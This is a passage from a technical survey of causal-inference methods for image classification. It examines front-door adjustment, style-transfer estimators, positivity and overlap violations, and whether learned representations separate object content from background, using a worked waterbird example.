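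For example, the first entry is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5. The two columns differ only because the photograph carries information about the site.

The inner sum averages each row over the two kinds of photograph, which are equally common. This gives 0.70 for a waterbird outline and 0.30 for a landbird outline. The effect of a waterbird photograph is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62. Back-door adjustment would give the same value if the designers had the notes. The ordinary prediction P(waterbird|x) is 0.78.

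The assistant's mistakes are essential here. Without them, two of the four cells in the second table would be empty.

Condition 1 fails if the annotators glance at the photograph. Suppose this raises the probability of "waterbird" by 0.05 when the photograph shows a waterbird and lowers it by 0.05 when it shows a landbird. The true effect rises to 0.67, but the formula still gives 0.62 because averaging over x′ cancels the photograph's direct effect.

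### Why Mao and colleagues' formula looks the same

The image-splitting theorem ends in Σ_r P̂(r|x) Σ_x′ P̂(y|r,x′) P(x′), which is line 4 with the representation r in place of m. The inner sums match because both derivations average over whole images to adjust for a back-door path into the variable that the labeller acts on.

The expanded graph of Mao and colleagues contains a front-door graph. The spurious factors W affect the causal factors Z, which affect the label Y, and a hidden cause confounds W and Y. W takes the place of the image, and Z is the mediator. The theorem requires only the second half of the front-door argument, because setting the image already sets Z.

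The outer sum in the front-door formula uses P(m|x), the first causal step, from the photograph to the outline, whereas the theorem's outer sum over r only averages over interchangeable encodings of one picture. Mao and colleagues note in a footnote that R is "not exactly a mediator", because it acts as a proxy for both X and Z. Their graph has no arrow from R to the label, since the annotators never saw the network's vector and changing it would not have changed what they wrote.

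### Style transfer as an estimator

Nguyen and colleagues choose semantic content as the mediator. They then need P(y|m,x′), where m is the content of one picture and x′ is a different picture. They combine the two using style transfer, a family of methods for redrawing one picture in the style of another, and classify the result.

Their first version uses a method called AdaIN. An encoder (a fixed VGG-19 network, trained beforehand on ImageNet) turns x and x′ into feature maps z and z′. A feature map has many channels, each of which is a grid of numbers covering the picture. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of a channel over its grid. AdaIN gives each channel of z the mean and spread of the same channel in z′:

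z̃ = μ(z′) + σ(z′) · (z − μ(z)) / σ(z)

A feature value that was two standard deviations above its channel's average stays two standard deviations above average, but the average and standard deviation are now those of x′. The program then mixes the result z̃ with the original features z, as αz̃ + (1 − α)z, and a decoder turns the mixture into a stylised image x̃.

The second version uses the Fourier transform, which writes a picture as a sum of waves. The amplitude A records how strong each wave is and the phase φ records where its crests lie. Nguyen and colleagues treat phase as content and amplitude as style, and build

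x̂ = FT⁻¹{[(1 − λ)·A(x) + λ·A(x′)] · e^(−jφ(x))}

where FT⁻¹ is the inverse transform, j is the imaginary unit and λ is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum. This version needs no training, though they expect its styles to be less diverse. A third version uses both kinds of stylised image.

Let f_y(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. The loss for one training picture is

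L(x, y) = −log[β·f_y(x) + ((1 − β)/K) · Σ_k f_y(x̃_k)]

with K = 3 style images, each from a different training environment. The first term, for the unaltered picture, is there because the stylised images vary so much that training fluctuated without it. To classify a new picture, the program again restyles it with three training images and averages in the same way. This takes time. On PACS, testing took 107 seconds, compared with 4 for ERM.

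This method averages over the stylised images inside the logarithm, whereas ordinary data augmentation would compute a separate loss for each one. Suppose β = 0 and the three images get probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The loss is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36, while augmentation would give an average loss of 0.47. Augmentation therefore gives a larger penalty for the style that the classifier gets wrong.

### What random styles teach the classifier

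The program draws each style image x′ independently of x and its label y. The style of x̃ therefore carries no information about the label, and a classifier that sees only the stylised images can do no better than P(y|m), a consequence that Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss. The formula instead uses P(y|m,x′), the share of label y among records in which x′ was the actual picture. In those records, x′ does carry information about the label because it provides evidence about the confounder.

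In the outline survey, 80% of the records with a waterbird outline are labeled "waterbird", since most of these records come from the coast. This gives P(y|m) = 0.80, but the inner sum should be 0.70. Using P(y|m) throughout instead of the inner sum gives 0.68 for a waterbird photograph, between the ordinary prediction of 0.78 and the true effect of 0.62. Random restyling removes the classifier's access to the original style but doesn't remove the association between content and confounder.

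The two weights make the method depart further from the formula. The search for good settings covered α from 0.4 to 0.8 and, for the AdaIN version, β from 0.25 to 0.55, depending on the dataset and test environment. The stylised features therefore keep much of the original style, and a quarter to a half of the output comes from the unaltered image.

If the content determines the label, none of this matters much, because P(y|m) and P(y|do(m)) are equal. Random styles are then a sensible way to discourage a classifier from using colour and texture, and I expect most of the method's benefit to come from this rather than from front-door adjustment.

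### The conditions applied to photographs

Front-door adjustment requires that all of the picture's influence on the label pass through its content. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it does, because annotators probably look only at semantic features such as the main object. This is plausible for animals in drawings, but if annotators use nothing except the picture's content, there is no confounding to remove. The adjustment is useful only where the labeller takes nothing but content from the picture and also uses information from elsewhere.

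Whether the content is free of confounding depends on what "content" means. If M is the animal, such as an elephant, it existed before the photograph, so the arrow runs from M to X and M is not a mediator. Where the photograph was taken also affects which animals appear in it. Nguyen and colleagues use "content" to mean something that an encoder computes from the finished picture. Only the picture then affects M, so conditions 2 and 3 hold automatically.

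Conditions 2 and 3 would hold just as well for the background, or for an exact copy of the picture. A copy also satisfies condition 1. Nguyen and colleagues reject a copy because it could carry confounding features into M, but none of the three conditions rules it out. The problem appears only in line 4, which needs records that combine the content m with a different picture x′, and no such records can exist when m is a copy of the picture.

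The graph therefore cannot guarantee that the encoder isolates the content. The paper's proof sketch assumes that M captures "all and only" the semantics, and relies on earlier work on style transfer to support this. The formulas give some reason to doubt the assumption. AdaIN shifts and rescales a channel uniformly across the grid, so the outline of a lake remains. Fourier phase preserves edges, including those in the background. Both methods can change an image's colors, but neither removes the water behind a waterbird.

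With α = 1, the stylised images also lost some of their content, and accuracy on PACS fell. Nguyen and colleagues say their method merely reverts to ERM if the mediator picks up spurious features. If the style transfer instead damages features that identify the class, the classifier could end up worse than ERM.

### Gradient steps, few examples and foundation models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, start from the same formula. Their method, CICF, splits a network into a first part h and a second part f, and takes M = h(x). Since h always returns the same output for the same picture, the outer sum reduces to a single term. They decide against estimating P(y|h(x),x′) by joining h(x) to the features of x′ and passing both to f, an approach similar to Mao and colleagues' readout, because f could ignore x′.

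CICF represents x′ by its effect on training instead. Let θ be the parameters of f and g(x′) the gradient of the loss on x′. The method substitutes

P(y|h(x), x′) → f with parameters θ − ε·g(x′), applied to h(x)

where ε is a step size. Averaging over x′ then amounts, to a first approximation, to one step along the average gradient ḡ. So CICF takes a trial step along ḡ, measures the loss after the step, and updates the original parameters to reduce that loss. To estimate ḡ cheaply, it sorts each class into three clusters and samples from all of them. The procedure resembles MAML, a meta-learning method that trains a network to perform well after a gradient step on other data, and Li and colleagues offer their derivation as a causal explanation of why MAML works.

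The weakest step is substituting training on x′ for conditioning on x′. These are different operations, and the paper connects them only by analogy, on the grounds that each training picture influences the predictions for others. The result also depends on the step size ε, although a causal effect has no step size. The experiments used an ε of 0.5 for a set of digits, 0.05 for PACS and 0.001 for two other datasets.

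The argument for the mediator has a similar gap. Li and colleagues say that h(x) intercepts every directed path because the network computes its output through h. That is true of the network's prediction, but Y in the formula is the annotator's label, and the annotator did not use the network. Earlier layers made better mediators in Li and colleagues' experiments, so they chose the earliest one they tried. Its features are close to the raw image and do not separate content from background.

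*CausalFSFG* (Yang, Xu and Peng, 2025) applies the formula to few-shot recognition, in which a network must distinguish similar classes, such as bird species, from as few as one labelled example each. Its confounder combines the full dataset, the subset available for training and the "fine-grained nature" of the classes. The full dataset is the same for every picture, so it is hard to see how it could confound image and label in the sense used here.

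The mediator is the set of feature maps from four layers of the network. One module computes four weights that add up to 1 and uses them to combine the layers. Yang and colleagues identify these weights with P(M|X), although they say how much each layer counts, not how probable each value of M is. For the inner sum, they add an average over the labelled examples to an average over the pictures awaiting classification:

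Σ_x P(y|m,x) P(x) = (1/|S|) Σ_s P(y|m,s) + (1/|Q|) Σ_q P(y|m,q)

As printed, the right-hand side adds up to 2 over all labels. In a test with five classes, one example and 15 unlabelled pictures per class, the averages should have weights of 5/80 and 75/80. The program does not compute the second average anyway. It highlights parts of each picture using that picture's own features, then reconstructs them from each class's examples and gives the highest score to the class with the smallest error. These techniques are reasonable for few-shot recognition, but they do not estimate the terms of the front-door formula.

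In *Bridge*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn to object detection with foundation models, large networks that others have trained on huge image collections. They keep a model such as DINOv2 frozen and train a detector on top of it. One such detector, trained on about 3,000 street scenes, took a bicycle near a pedestrian for a "rider". The front-door formula would require averaging the detector's output over many images, so Hong and colleagues move the averages inside the network:

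P(y|do(x)) ≈ P(y | E[X′] + E[M])

For a nonlinear network, this is only an approximation. A true average E[X′] would also be the same for every picture, so it could only add a constant. Bridge instead computes its estimate by reweighting the current picture's features and projecting them onto a small number of learned basis vectors. The basis vectors reflect the whole training set, but the current picture replaces x′.

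The mediator is a convolution of the input features, trained only through the detection loss. Adding the whole block to frozen models raised mean average precision, the standard score for detection, by an average of 1.8 to 4.5 points across five benchmarks. The projection discards fine detail, which may by itself improve detection.

| Work | Mediator | How other images enter | What separates content from the rest |
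|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Encoder features or Fourier phase | As sources of style | The style-transfer method |
| Li and colleagues | Output of an early layer | Through a gradient step | Nothing specific |
| Yang and colleagues | Feature maps from four layers | As labelled examples to compare with | The classification loss |
| Hong and colleagues | Convolution of frozen features | Through learned basis vectors | The detection loss |

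### Adjusting for part of the effect

Adjusting for a mediator as if it were a confounder can remove the effect that one wants to measure. Suppose the designers of the outline survey find the site notes. Adjusting for the site alone gives the correct effects, 0.62 for a waterbird photograph and 0.38 for a landbird photograph. If they also adjust for the outline, they get 0.5 for both, because the photograph has its effect only through the outline and this adjustment holds the outline's distribution fixed.

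Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, describe a version of this error in real datasets. Some methods divide the training pictures by context, such as sky or ground, and look for features that work equally well in every group. This is a form of back-door adjustment with the context s as the confounder. If the groups differ only in context, the effect is

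P(y|do(x)) = Σ_s Σ_m P(y|x,s,m) P(m|x) P(s)

But birds photographed against the sky usually have their wings spread, so grouping images by sky also groups them by whether the wings are spread. The method then uses P(m|x,s) instead of P(m|x) and discards the wings along with the sky.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the animal pictures in NICO, a dataset that labels each photograph with both its object and its context. They kept some contexts of each animal for testing only. A plain ResNet-18 got 42.6% right. Three methods that received the context labels scored between 41.2% and 43.0%, so the labels hardly helped. Over-adjustment could explain this, although such methods can fail for other reasons. Wang and colleagues' method reached 46.6% without the labels. It trains two complementary attention maps, one for causal features and one for context, and repeatedly regroups the pictures using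 the context map.

Style transfer can lead to the same error. If two species differ mainly in plumage colour, giving each bird the colours of a random picture removes part of what the labeller used to tell them apart.

### A weaker front-door criterion

The three conditions are sufficient for the formula, but the formula can also hold without them. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, prove that two conditions are enough:

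- there is no open back-door path from X to M;
- given M, there is no open path from X to Y that starts with an arrow out of X. (If X is a set of variables, only paths that do not return to the set count.)

The first is the old condition 3. The second replaces conditions 1 and 2 and is weaker than the two together. Suppose the assistant in the outline survey also writes a remark about each bird, and the annotator reads it. The remark does not depend on the photograph, but the assistant's mood affects both the remark and the outline. This opens a back-door path from the outline to the label that the photograph does not block, so the old criterion fails. Under the new criterion, the formula still holds if the designers record the remark and include it in M.

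This could help when the mediator consists of several recorded items, such as a radiologist's measurements and comments. It helps little with content that an encoder extracts from a picture, because the old condition 2 already holds there. For photographs, the doubtful requirement is that the content captures the picture's whole influence on the label. Wu and Robeva prove that this requirement is necessary. If any directed path from X to Y avoids M, the formula is wrong for some distribution that fits the graph.

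Their second condition is necessary in the same sense. Their example has two independent coin tosses, X and Y, and a variable M that depends on both. Setting X has no effect on Y, so the probability that Y = 0 should stay at 1/2, but the formula gives 8/15. A caption could cause this problem if its writer had seen both the picture and the label.

Wu and Robeva also assume positivity throughout. The careless assistant in the outline survey provides the combinations this requires, but an encoder that always extracts the same content from the same picture does not.

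## Combinations of object and background missing from the data

Both estimation formulas combine different pictures. To classify a waterbird, Mao and colleagues average P(y|z,w′) over the backgrounds w′ of all training pictures. The front-door formula averages P(y|m,x′) over all training pictures x′, many of which show something else. Each term is the share of records with a given combination that have the label y:

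P(y|z,w′) = P(y,z,w′) / P(z,w′)

If the combination never occurs, the right-hand side is 0/0. The positivity condition prevents this. The first formula requires P(z|w′) > 0 for every background w′ that occurs, and the second requires P(m|x′) > 0 for every picture x′. *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021) calls a condition like the first one "functional positivity", where both parts are functions of the same observed data.

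Mao and colleagues' third assumption equates the network's output for any two pictures with P(y|z,w′). This makes sense only if that probability is defined, but positivity is not among their three assumptions.

### One empty cell

In the worked adjustment, half of the pictures show water, and annotators write "waterbird" on 98% of waterbird shapes over water and 80% of those over land. Now suppose that no waterbird shape ever appears over land. The data no longer contain the 80%, and any number q from 0 to 1 could take its place:

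effect = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × q

The effect could lie anywhere from 0.49 to 0.99. More pictures from the same source would only make the 0.98 more precise.

The predicted label is less uncertain than the effect, because it is "landbird" only if q is below 0.02. This threshold depends on how common water is in the pictures. If only a quarter of them showed water, the effect would range from 0.245 to 0.995, and the predicted label would be "landbird" for any q below 0.34.

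A cell can be empty because the combination is impossible or because it is rare and the sample missed it. A larger sample helps only in the second case. Chatton and Lefebvre (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, attribute impossible combinations, called structural violations, to an ill-defined target population and note that no statistical procedure can fix them. One can instead change the question by averaging only over backgrounds where the object can appear. For the waterbird shape, that leaves only water, so the average is 0.98, the same as the ordinary prediction.

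### Small cells in real datasets

The Waterbirds training set has no empty cells at the level of land and water. These are the counts from *Mind the GAP*, with the share of waterbirds on each background:

| Background | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Share of waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3,498 | 56 | 1.6% |
| Water | 184 | 1,057 | 85.2% |

About 74% of the 4,795 pictures have a land background, so when the formula computes the effect of a waterbird shape, that share of the average depends on the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. If annotators called 80% of them waterbirds, as in the worked example, the standard error for that group would be about 5 percentage points. For the 1,057 waterbirds on water, it would be 0.4 points if annotators called 98% of them waterbirds. Without the 56 pictures, the effect could be anything from about 0.26 to 1, even if every waterbird on water had the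 label "waterbird".

The number of pictures per combination falls quickly as the categories become finer. Sagawa and colleagues listed 17 kinds of waterbird and used two kinds of forest, which makes 34 possible combinations for 56 pictures. CelebA has a similar imbalance, with blond men making up only 2% of the men in its training set, but there are still 1,387 pictures of them.

Mao and colleagues pair pictures within a category, so each of the 56 waterbirds on land can be the second image in a pair with any of the 1,113 waterbirds, which gives about 62,000 different pairs. These pairs provide less new data than 62,000 separately labeled images would, because they reuse the same 56 labels and no annotator ever saw a combined picture.

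In the ten-class Colored MNIST, each digit appears in training only on its own two background colours. Mao and colleagues report 51.4% accuracy on its test set, compared with 8.3% for ERM. This gain must depend on how the network behaves on combinations outside its training data, because the data provide no label frequencies for the missing pairs.

### When the picture determines its own content

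*An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) states the front-door version of positivity for a yes/no cause, which requires every value of the mediator to occur both with and without the cause. An encoder that computes m = h(x) normally violates this. If m is "elephant", P(m|x′) is 1 for pictures of elephants and 0 for all others, but the front-door formula also uses the others.

If the assistant in the outline survey never traces the wrong bird, no landbird photograph comes with a waterbird outline, so half of the inner sum has no data. Annotators write "waterbird" on 86% of the waterbird outlines, which puts the effect between 0.43 and 0.93. Tian and Pearl's bounds give the same range from the photographs and labels alone, so using the mediator does not narrow it. The same happens whenever the content is a function of the picture. With 1,000 equally common classes, the width of the range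 is 0.999.

If the site were recorded, back-door adjustment could still identify the effect, because both kinds of photograph come from both sites. The result would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Whether positivity holds therefore depends on the estimation route as well as the dataset, so *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption separately for each route it compares.

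Mao and colleagues describe Z as "a direct function of W". If this is taken literally, each w′ allows only one z, so the same difficulty arises and the same bounds apply. Puli and colleagues show the effect on a regression. Suppose the outcome is z + h(t), where t is the observed input and the confounder z equals h(t). Any function αz + βh(t) with α + β = 2 then fits the data perfectly. Likewise, the data don't determine a unique readout when both of its inputs come from one picture.

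Chance variation in Z would allow several shapes to occur with one background. But Mao and colleagues' W includes the texture of feathers as well as patches of water. If x′ shows a woodpecker, w′ includes woodpecker feathers, and the data contain no gull's shape covered in woodpecker feathers. Restricting W to the scenery would avoid such combinations, but it would also mean no longer adjusting for feather texture.

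### Many weak clues

Many details of the background together may nearly determine the object, even if no single detail does. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, study strict overlap, a stronger condition than positivity. It requires the probability of each value of the cause to stay between η and 1 − η for some fixed η > 0. Common estimators need strict overlap for their accuracy guarantees.

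Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and that each of many independent background details appears in 60% of waterbird pictures and 40% of landbird pictures. A picture with one such detail shows a waterbird with probability 0.6. If we check eight details and all are present, the odds are 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 to 1, a probability of 0.96. A program that only counts how many of 100 such details are present classifies about 98% of pictures correctly without using the bird itself.

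D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier can predict the cause from the adjustment variables with accuracy above 1 − η. Here, η can be at most about 0.02, and it shrinks towards zero as details are added. The problem is less severe when the details are strongly correlated. For example, if sand, waves and a low horizon all just indicate the coast, waves and a low horizon add little information beyond sand.

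*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) proves that if a growing set of observed causes lets one reconstruct a hidden confounder, positivity fails in the limit. If a photograph is detailed enough to show which site it came from, recovering the missing site notes would not help, because no record combines that photograph with the other site.

### Adjusting for a summary

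This problem also arises with text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask how the politeness of an email affects the time until a reply. The topic may confound the comparison, so one would like to adjust for the whole text. But the text determines whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1. A model given both the text and a politeness label may not use the label.

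One remedy is to adjust for a summary of each email instead of its full text. Researchers train a network to predict the outcome separately for polite and rude emails, and use the two predictions for each email as its summary. The summary should keep whatever confounds the comparison and drop wording that only reveals the tone. Researchers can then check whether polite and rude emails have similar summaries.

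For the bird pictures, the corresponding summary of a background would be its label rates with each shape, which are (0.98, 0.20) for water and (0.80, 0.02) for land. Every lake would get the same summary, so thousands of backgrounds that each occur once would merge into two large groups. This solves the problem of unique backgrounds but not that of missing combinations, because learning the summary for land requires some waterbirds over land.

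In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) call the underlying assumption separability, meaning that neither the feature of interest nor the confounding features can be a function of the other. They prove that separability implies overlap. They also warn against training the summary to predict the feature of interest, as some popular methods do, because the summary would again contain the information that made overlap fail.

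*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) applies the approach to more than 9,000 photographs of protests to estimate whether a night-time scene makes a protest look more violent. Night photographs contain more fire, smoke and police. Imai and Nakamura reproduced each picture with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and learned a summary from the generator's internal representation, which has 16,384 numbers instead of the picture's 786,432. The estimated effect of night was less than half the raw difference. The same network applied directly to the pixels gave a much larger estimate.

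The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody knows the true effect. The task is also easier than object recognition, because it is easy to imagine most protests by day or by night. An ImageNet classifier would have to separate 1,000 kinds of object from their surroundings, and many of those objects are rarely found outside their usual surroundings.

### Ways to fill the cell

A network returns a number for any r and x′, so its output does not show whether a cell is empty. Suppose the data contain only three cells of the worked example: 0.98 for waterbirds over water, 0.20 for landbirds over water and 0.02 for landbirds over land. The table shows how several methods would fill the fourth, waterbirds over land. The true values are 0.80 for that cell and 0.89 for the effect.

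| Method | Waterbird over land | Effect of waterbird shape |
|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the background only for landbirds | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Network that uses the shape only over water | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Additive model | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Restyled pictures that keep their labels | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| New pictures, all from the coast | 0.99 | 0.985 |
| New pictures with the usual mix of sites | 0.80 | 0.89 |

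Both networks fit the three known cells exactly, so the data do not favour either.

The additive model assumes that moving from water to land lowers the label rate by the same amount for both birds, so it gives 0.98 − (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.80. The model is correct here because of how the example's numbers were chosen, but the three known cells can't test it, since it fits any three values. *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition* (2024) replaces positivity with an additive assumption for numerical outcomes. In its simulations, the new estimators converged on the right answer while the usual regression became unstable.

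Nguyen and colleagues create missing combinations by style transfer and train on each stylised picture with the original picture's label. This assumes that a given content has the same label rate in every style. In the example, keeping the label copies the 98% rate from water to land. This erases the difference between 98% and 80%, which is part of what the designer wanted to learn. The copied labels are correct only if the object alone determines the label, as in Waterbirds.

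Image generators can draw combinations that no one has photographed. In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao and colleagues report that their generator-based method reaches 29.6% accuracy on the ten-class Colored MNIST test set. However, a generator can also reproduce the old associations. Imai and Nakamura point out that a language model told to change one concept may change correlated concepts too. Similarly, an image generator told to put a gull in a forest may draw a bird that looks less like a gull.

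Even a perfect image of a missing combination needs a label. Puli and colleagues describe a method that changes the input step by step until its confounding part has the required value, provided these changes do not otherwise affect the outcome. The method then uses the ordinary prediction for the changed input. In the bird example, it would move a waterbird from water to land and use the label rate for waterbirds over land. Their theorem therefore requires that the changed input could occur in the source.

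The remaining option is to collect data, which may take less work than it sounds. About 100 labelled pictures of waterbirds over land would reduce the standard error for the empty cell to 4 points, and its contribution to the error in the effect to 2 points. The annotators have to follow the same procedure as for the original dataset, including the use of site notes. The new pictures also need the same mix of sites as other land pictures. If the designers photograph every bird in coastal woods, all the notes read "coast", and the annotators call 99% of the birds waterbirds instead of 80%.

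### Checks before adjusting

The simplest check is a table that counts the images for each combination of object and background, like the one for Waterbirds. If the dataset has no background labels, labelling a few hundred pictures by hand is enough for a start. But a zero in such a sample is weak evidence that the combination is impossible. If none of 300 land pictures shows a waterbird, the true share could still be about 1%.

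Another check is to cover each object with a rectangle and train a classifier to name the object from the rest of the image. A mask that followed the outline would reveal the object's shape. By D'Amour and colleagues' result, an accuracy of 99% means that η is at most 0.01. A lower accuracy does not prove that overlap is good. In the Waterbirds training set, guessing the bird from land or water alone is right 95% of the time. This shows only that η is at most 0.05, but the table has a cell with a share of 0.016.

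To find the gaps, Imai and Nakamura plot the estimated probability of the feature given the summary and look for values near 0 or 1. They also suggest a score, developed by Wang and Jordan, that measures how far the two sets of values are from covering every combination. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) uses decision trees to describe the regions where one value of the cause is missing. For pictures, the designer could use a tree built on tags such as "forest" or "snow" to work out which photographs to look for.

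One can also test the trained readout on mixed pairs. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (Jesson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) treats a missing combination as an out-of-distribution input. Its method samples many versions of a network by randomly switching off some of the units, and withholds an answer when the versions disagree too much. On the paper's benchmarks, this led to smaller errors than withholding answers whenever the estimated probability of the cause was close to 0 or 1. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because the versions may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

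Finally, the designer can set every empty cell to 0, then to 1, and compare the predicted labels. If a picture's label stays the same, the missing combinations don't affect it. If it changes, the classifier should abstain or the designer should collect the missing combination. More elaborate bounds do not remove the need for these combinations. Jalaldoust and colleagues, for example, bound a classifier's error in a new environment but still assume that every combination of observed values has non-zero probability.

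## What a learned representation must keep and separate

Both estimation routes treat the bird and the background as if they had been recorded separately, but a classifier starts from pixels and has to get both from a learned representation. The theorem of Mao and colleagues therefore requires the encoder to keep all the causal information in the picture, and the network as a whole to separate that information from the spurious part.

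### Keeping is the easier demand

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a common definition of keeping enough information, in which a representation R of an image X is sufficient for the label Y if I(X;Y) = I(R;Y). Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The raw image is sufficient, because the two sides are identical when R = X. The raw image and any reversible scrambling of its pixels also meet Mao and colleagues' condition that images with different causal factors get different vectors, and the scrambled versions are sufficient too.

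An encoder can predict the source labels perfectly and still lose the causal factors. Suppose every waterbird in the source images is over water and every landbird is over land. A single number that records the background is then sufficient to predict the label, but it cannot distinguish a waterbird from a landbird when both are over land.

Mao and colleagues' condition is stricter in this respect but still weak. Two vectors count as different even if they differ only in the ninth decimal place, and a small readout can't use a difference that small. Separation is therefore the more demanding requirement, and an encoder that keeps everything leaves the readout to do all the separating.

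### Three encoders

Mao and colleagues propose three kinds of encoder and argue that each keeps the causal information. One is the VAE, whose training maximises

E[log p(x|r)] − KL(q(r|x) ‖ p(r))

The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction, and the KL term penalizes the information stored in r. Mao and colleagues reason that a network trained to reconstruct the image should keep everything the labeller needs. But the reconstruction term sums errors over pixels, regardless of what those pixels depict.

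Suppose webbed feet are visible in half of all pictures, independently of everything else, and change k pixels by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A VAE that doesn't encode them reconstructs the average of the two cases, which is off by 0.1 at each of those pixels. If the decoder's pixel noise has a standard deviation of 1, this error adds k × 0.1²/2 = 0.005k to the loss. Encoding the detail in full adds at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In a photograph of 50,000 pixels, fully encoding webbing that covers fewer than about 140 of them therefore increases the loss, even if the webbing determines the label. This matters less for Colored MNIST, the only dataset on which Mao and colleagues use a VAE, because the digits are large.

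Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or distorting its colours. It trains the encoder to give the two copies similar vectors and different pictures dissimilar ones. Mao and colleagues say that the resulting vectors don't depend on these alterations, called augmentations, but keep all the causal information. That is true only if the augmentations don't change anything the labeller uses.

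Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues tested this directly in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). They rendered pictures of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, with known positions and colours. They trained encoders with different augmentations, then tried to predict each property from the representation. The table gives accuracy for the object's class, where guessing would score 0.14, and R² (the share of variance explained) for the other properties.

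| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the encoder kept the background colour perfectly and lost the object's class altogether. Adding colour distortion preserved the class but removed most of the information about the object's own colour. Some of what remained may have come from the class, since class and colour are related in this dataset. SimCLR, one of the encoders that Mao and colleagues use, combines crops with colour distortion. Where colour belongs in Z, as it may for skin lesions, such an encoder discards information that Z should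 contain.

The last option is a network already trained on a large labelled dataset. Mao and colleagues argue that such networks generalise better, which suggests that they keep robust features. However, training on labels rewards an encoder only for features that help predict those labels, and if the background already predicts them, the shape adds little to the prediction.

They later concede that supervised encoders "may lose causal information". They use this to explain why their method did worse than RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, on ImageNet-Rendition with two of the three supervised networks. Other results on the same test fit this explanation less well. Their method gained 5 to 7 percentage points over ERM with supervised encoders but less than 2 with contrastive ones. If supervised encoders had lost more of Z, one might have expected the opposite.

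### Pictures alone do not reveal the split

A representation is disentangled if each factor behind the pictures has its own coordinate. This would make separation easy, since the readout could use one coordinate for the bird and another for the background, but unlabelled pictures do not determine which coordinates are correct.

Suppose two independent standard normal numbers produce each picture, a for the bird's shape and b for the background. Define

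u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The numbers u and v are also independent and standard normal, and a and b can be recovered from them. A generator that starts from u and v can therefore produce exactly the same collection of pictures, although changing u alters both the bird and the background. No method that uses only the pictures can determine which pair is the real one.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that any two or more independent factors with a density can be remixed in infinitely many ways that make every new coordinate depend on every old one without changing the distribution. They expect a similar result for factors that are not independent.

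Disentanglement may still be possible on real images, which may have structure that a method can exploit, but the theorem means that success depends on assumptions that fit the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the good models seemed impossible to identify without knowing the true factors.

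Mao and colleagues have labels, so the theorem does not apply directly to their readout. But in a single source environment, the labels are associated with both the bird and the background, so they do not distinguish between the two.

### When augmentations reveal the content

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a more encouraging result. They write an image as x = f(c, s), where c is its content and s its style, and an augmented copy as x̃ = f(c, s̃), with the same content and a new style. An encoder g "block-identifies" the content if g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h, so that the representation contains all the information about c and nothing else. Block-identification is weaker than disentanglement because h may mix the content variables with one another.

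If there are n content variables, an encoder with n outputs between 0 and 1 block-identifies them when it minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

H is entropy, which is highest when the outputs are spread evenly over the available space. Minimizing the squared difference removes the style, because an encoder that responded to s would give the two copies different vectors. The entropy term keeps the content, because the outputs can fill n dimensions only if the encoder uses all n content variables. Contrastive learning approximates this loss when it compares each picture with many others.

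The theorem has several conditions:

- f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the picture determines both c and s.
- The variables are continuous, and nearly every combination of content and style has positive density. This is a form of positivity.
- Augmentation never changes the content.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and its new value can be anything close to the old one.
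- The designer knows n, has unlimited data and finds the best possible encoder.

Knowing n, the number of content variables, matters in practice. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments, encoders with fewer than n outputs lost some of the content, while those with more than n used the extra outputs for style, which raises the entropy. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers for every image, and that size was not based on the number of content variables in pictures of birds.

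The bigger limitation is that "content" means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged. Cropping a photograph of a gull on a lake and distorting its colours does not replace the lake with a forest. The lake therefore counts as content, and an encoder that satisfied the theorem perfectly would keep it. To make the background count as style, the designer would need an augmentation that replaces it, which requires a way to find the bird's outline.

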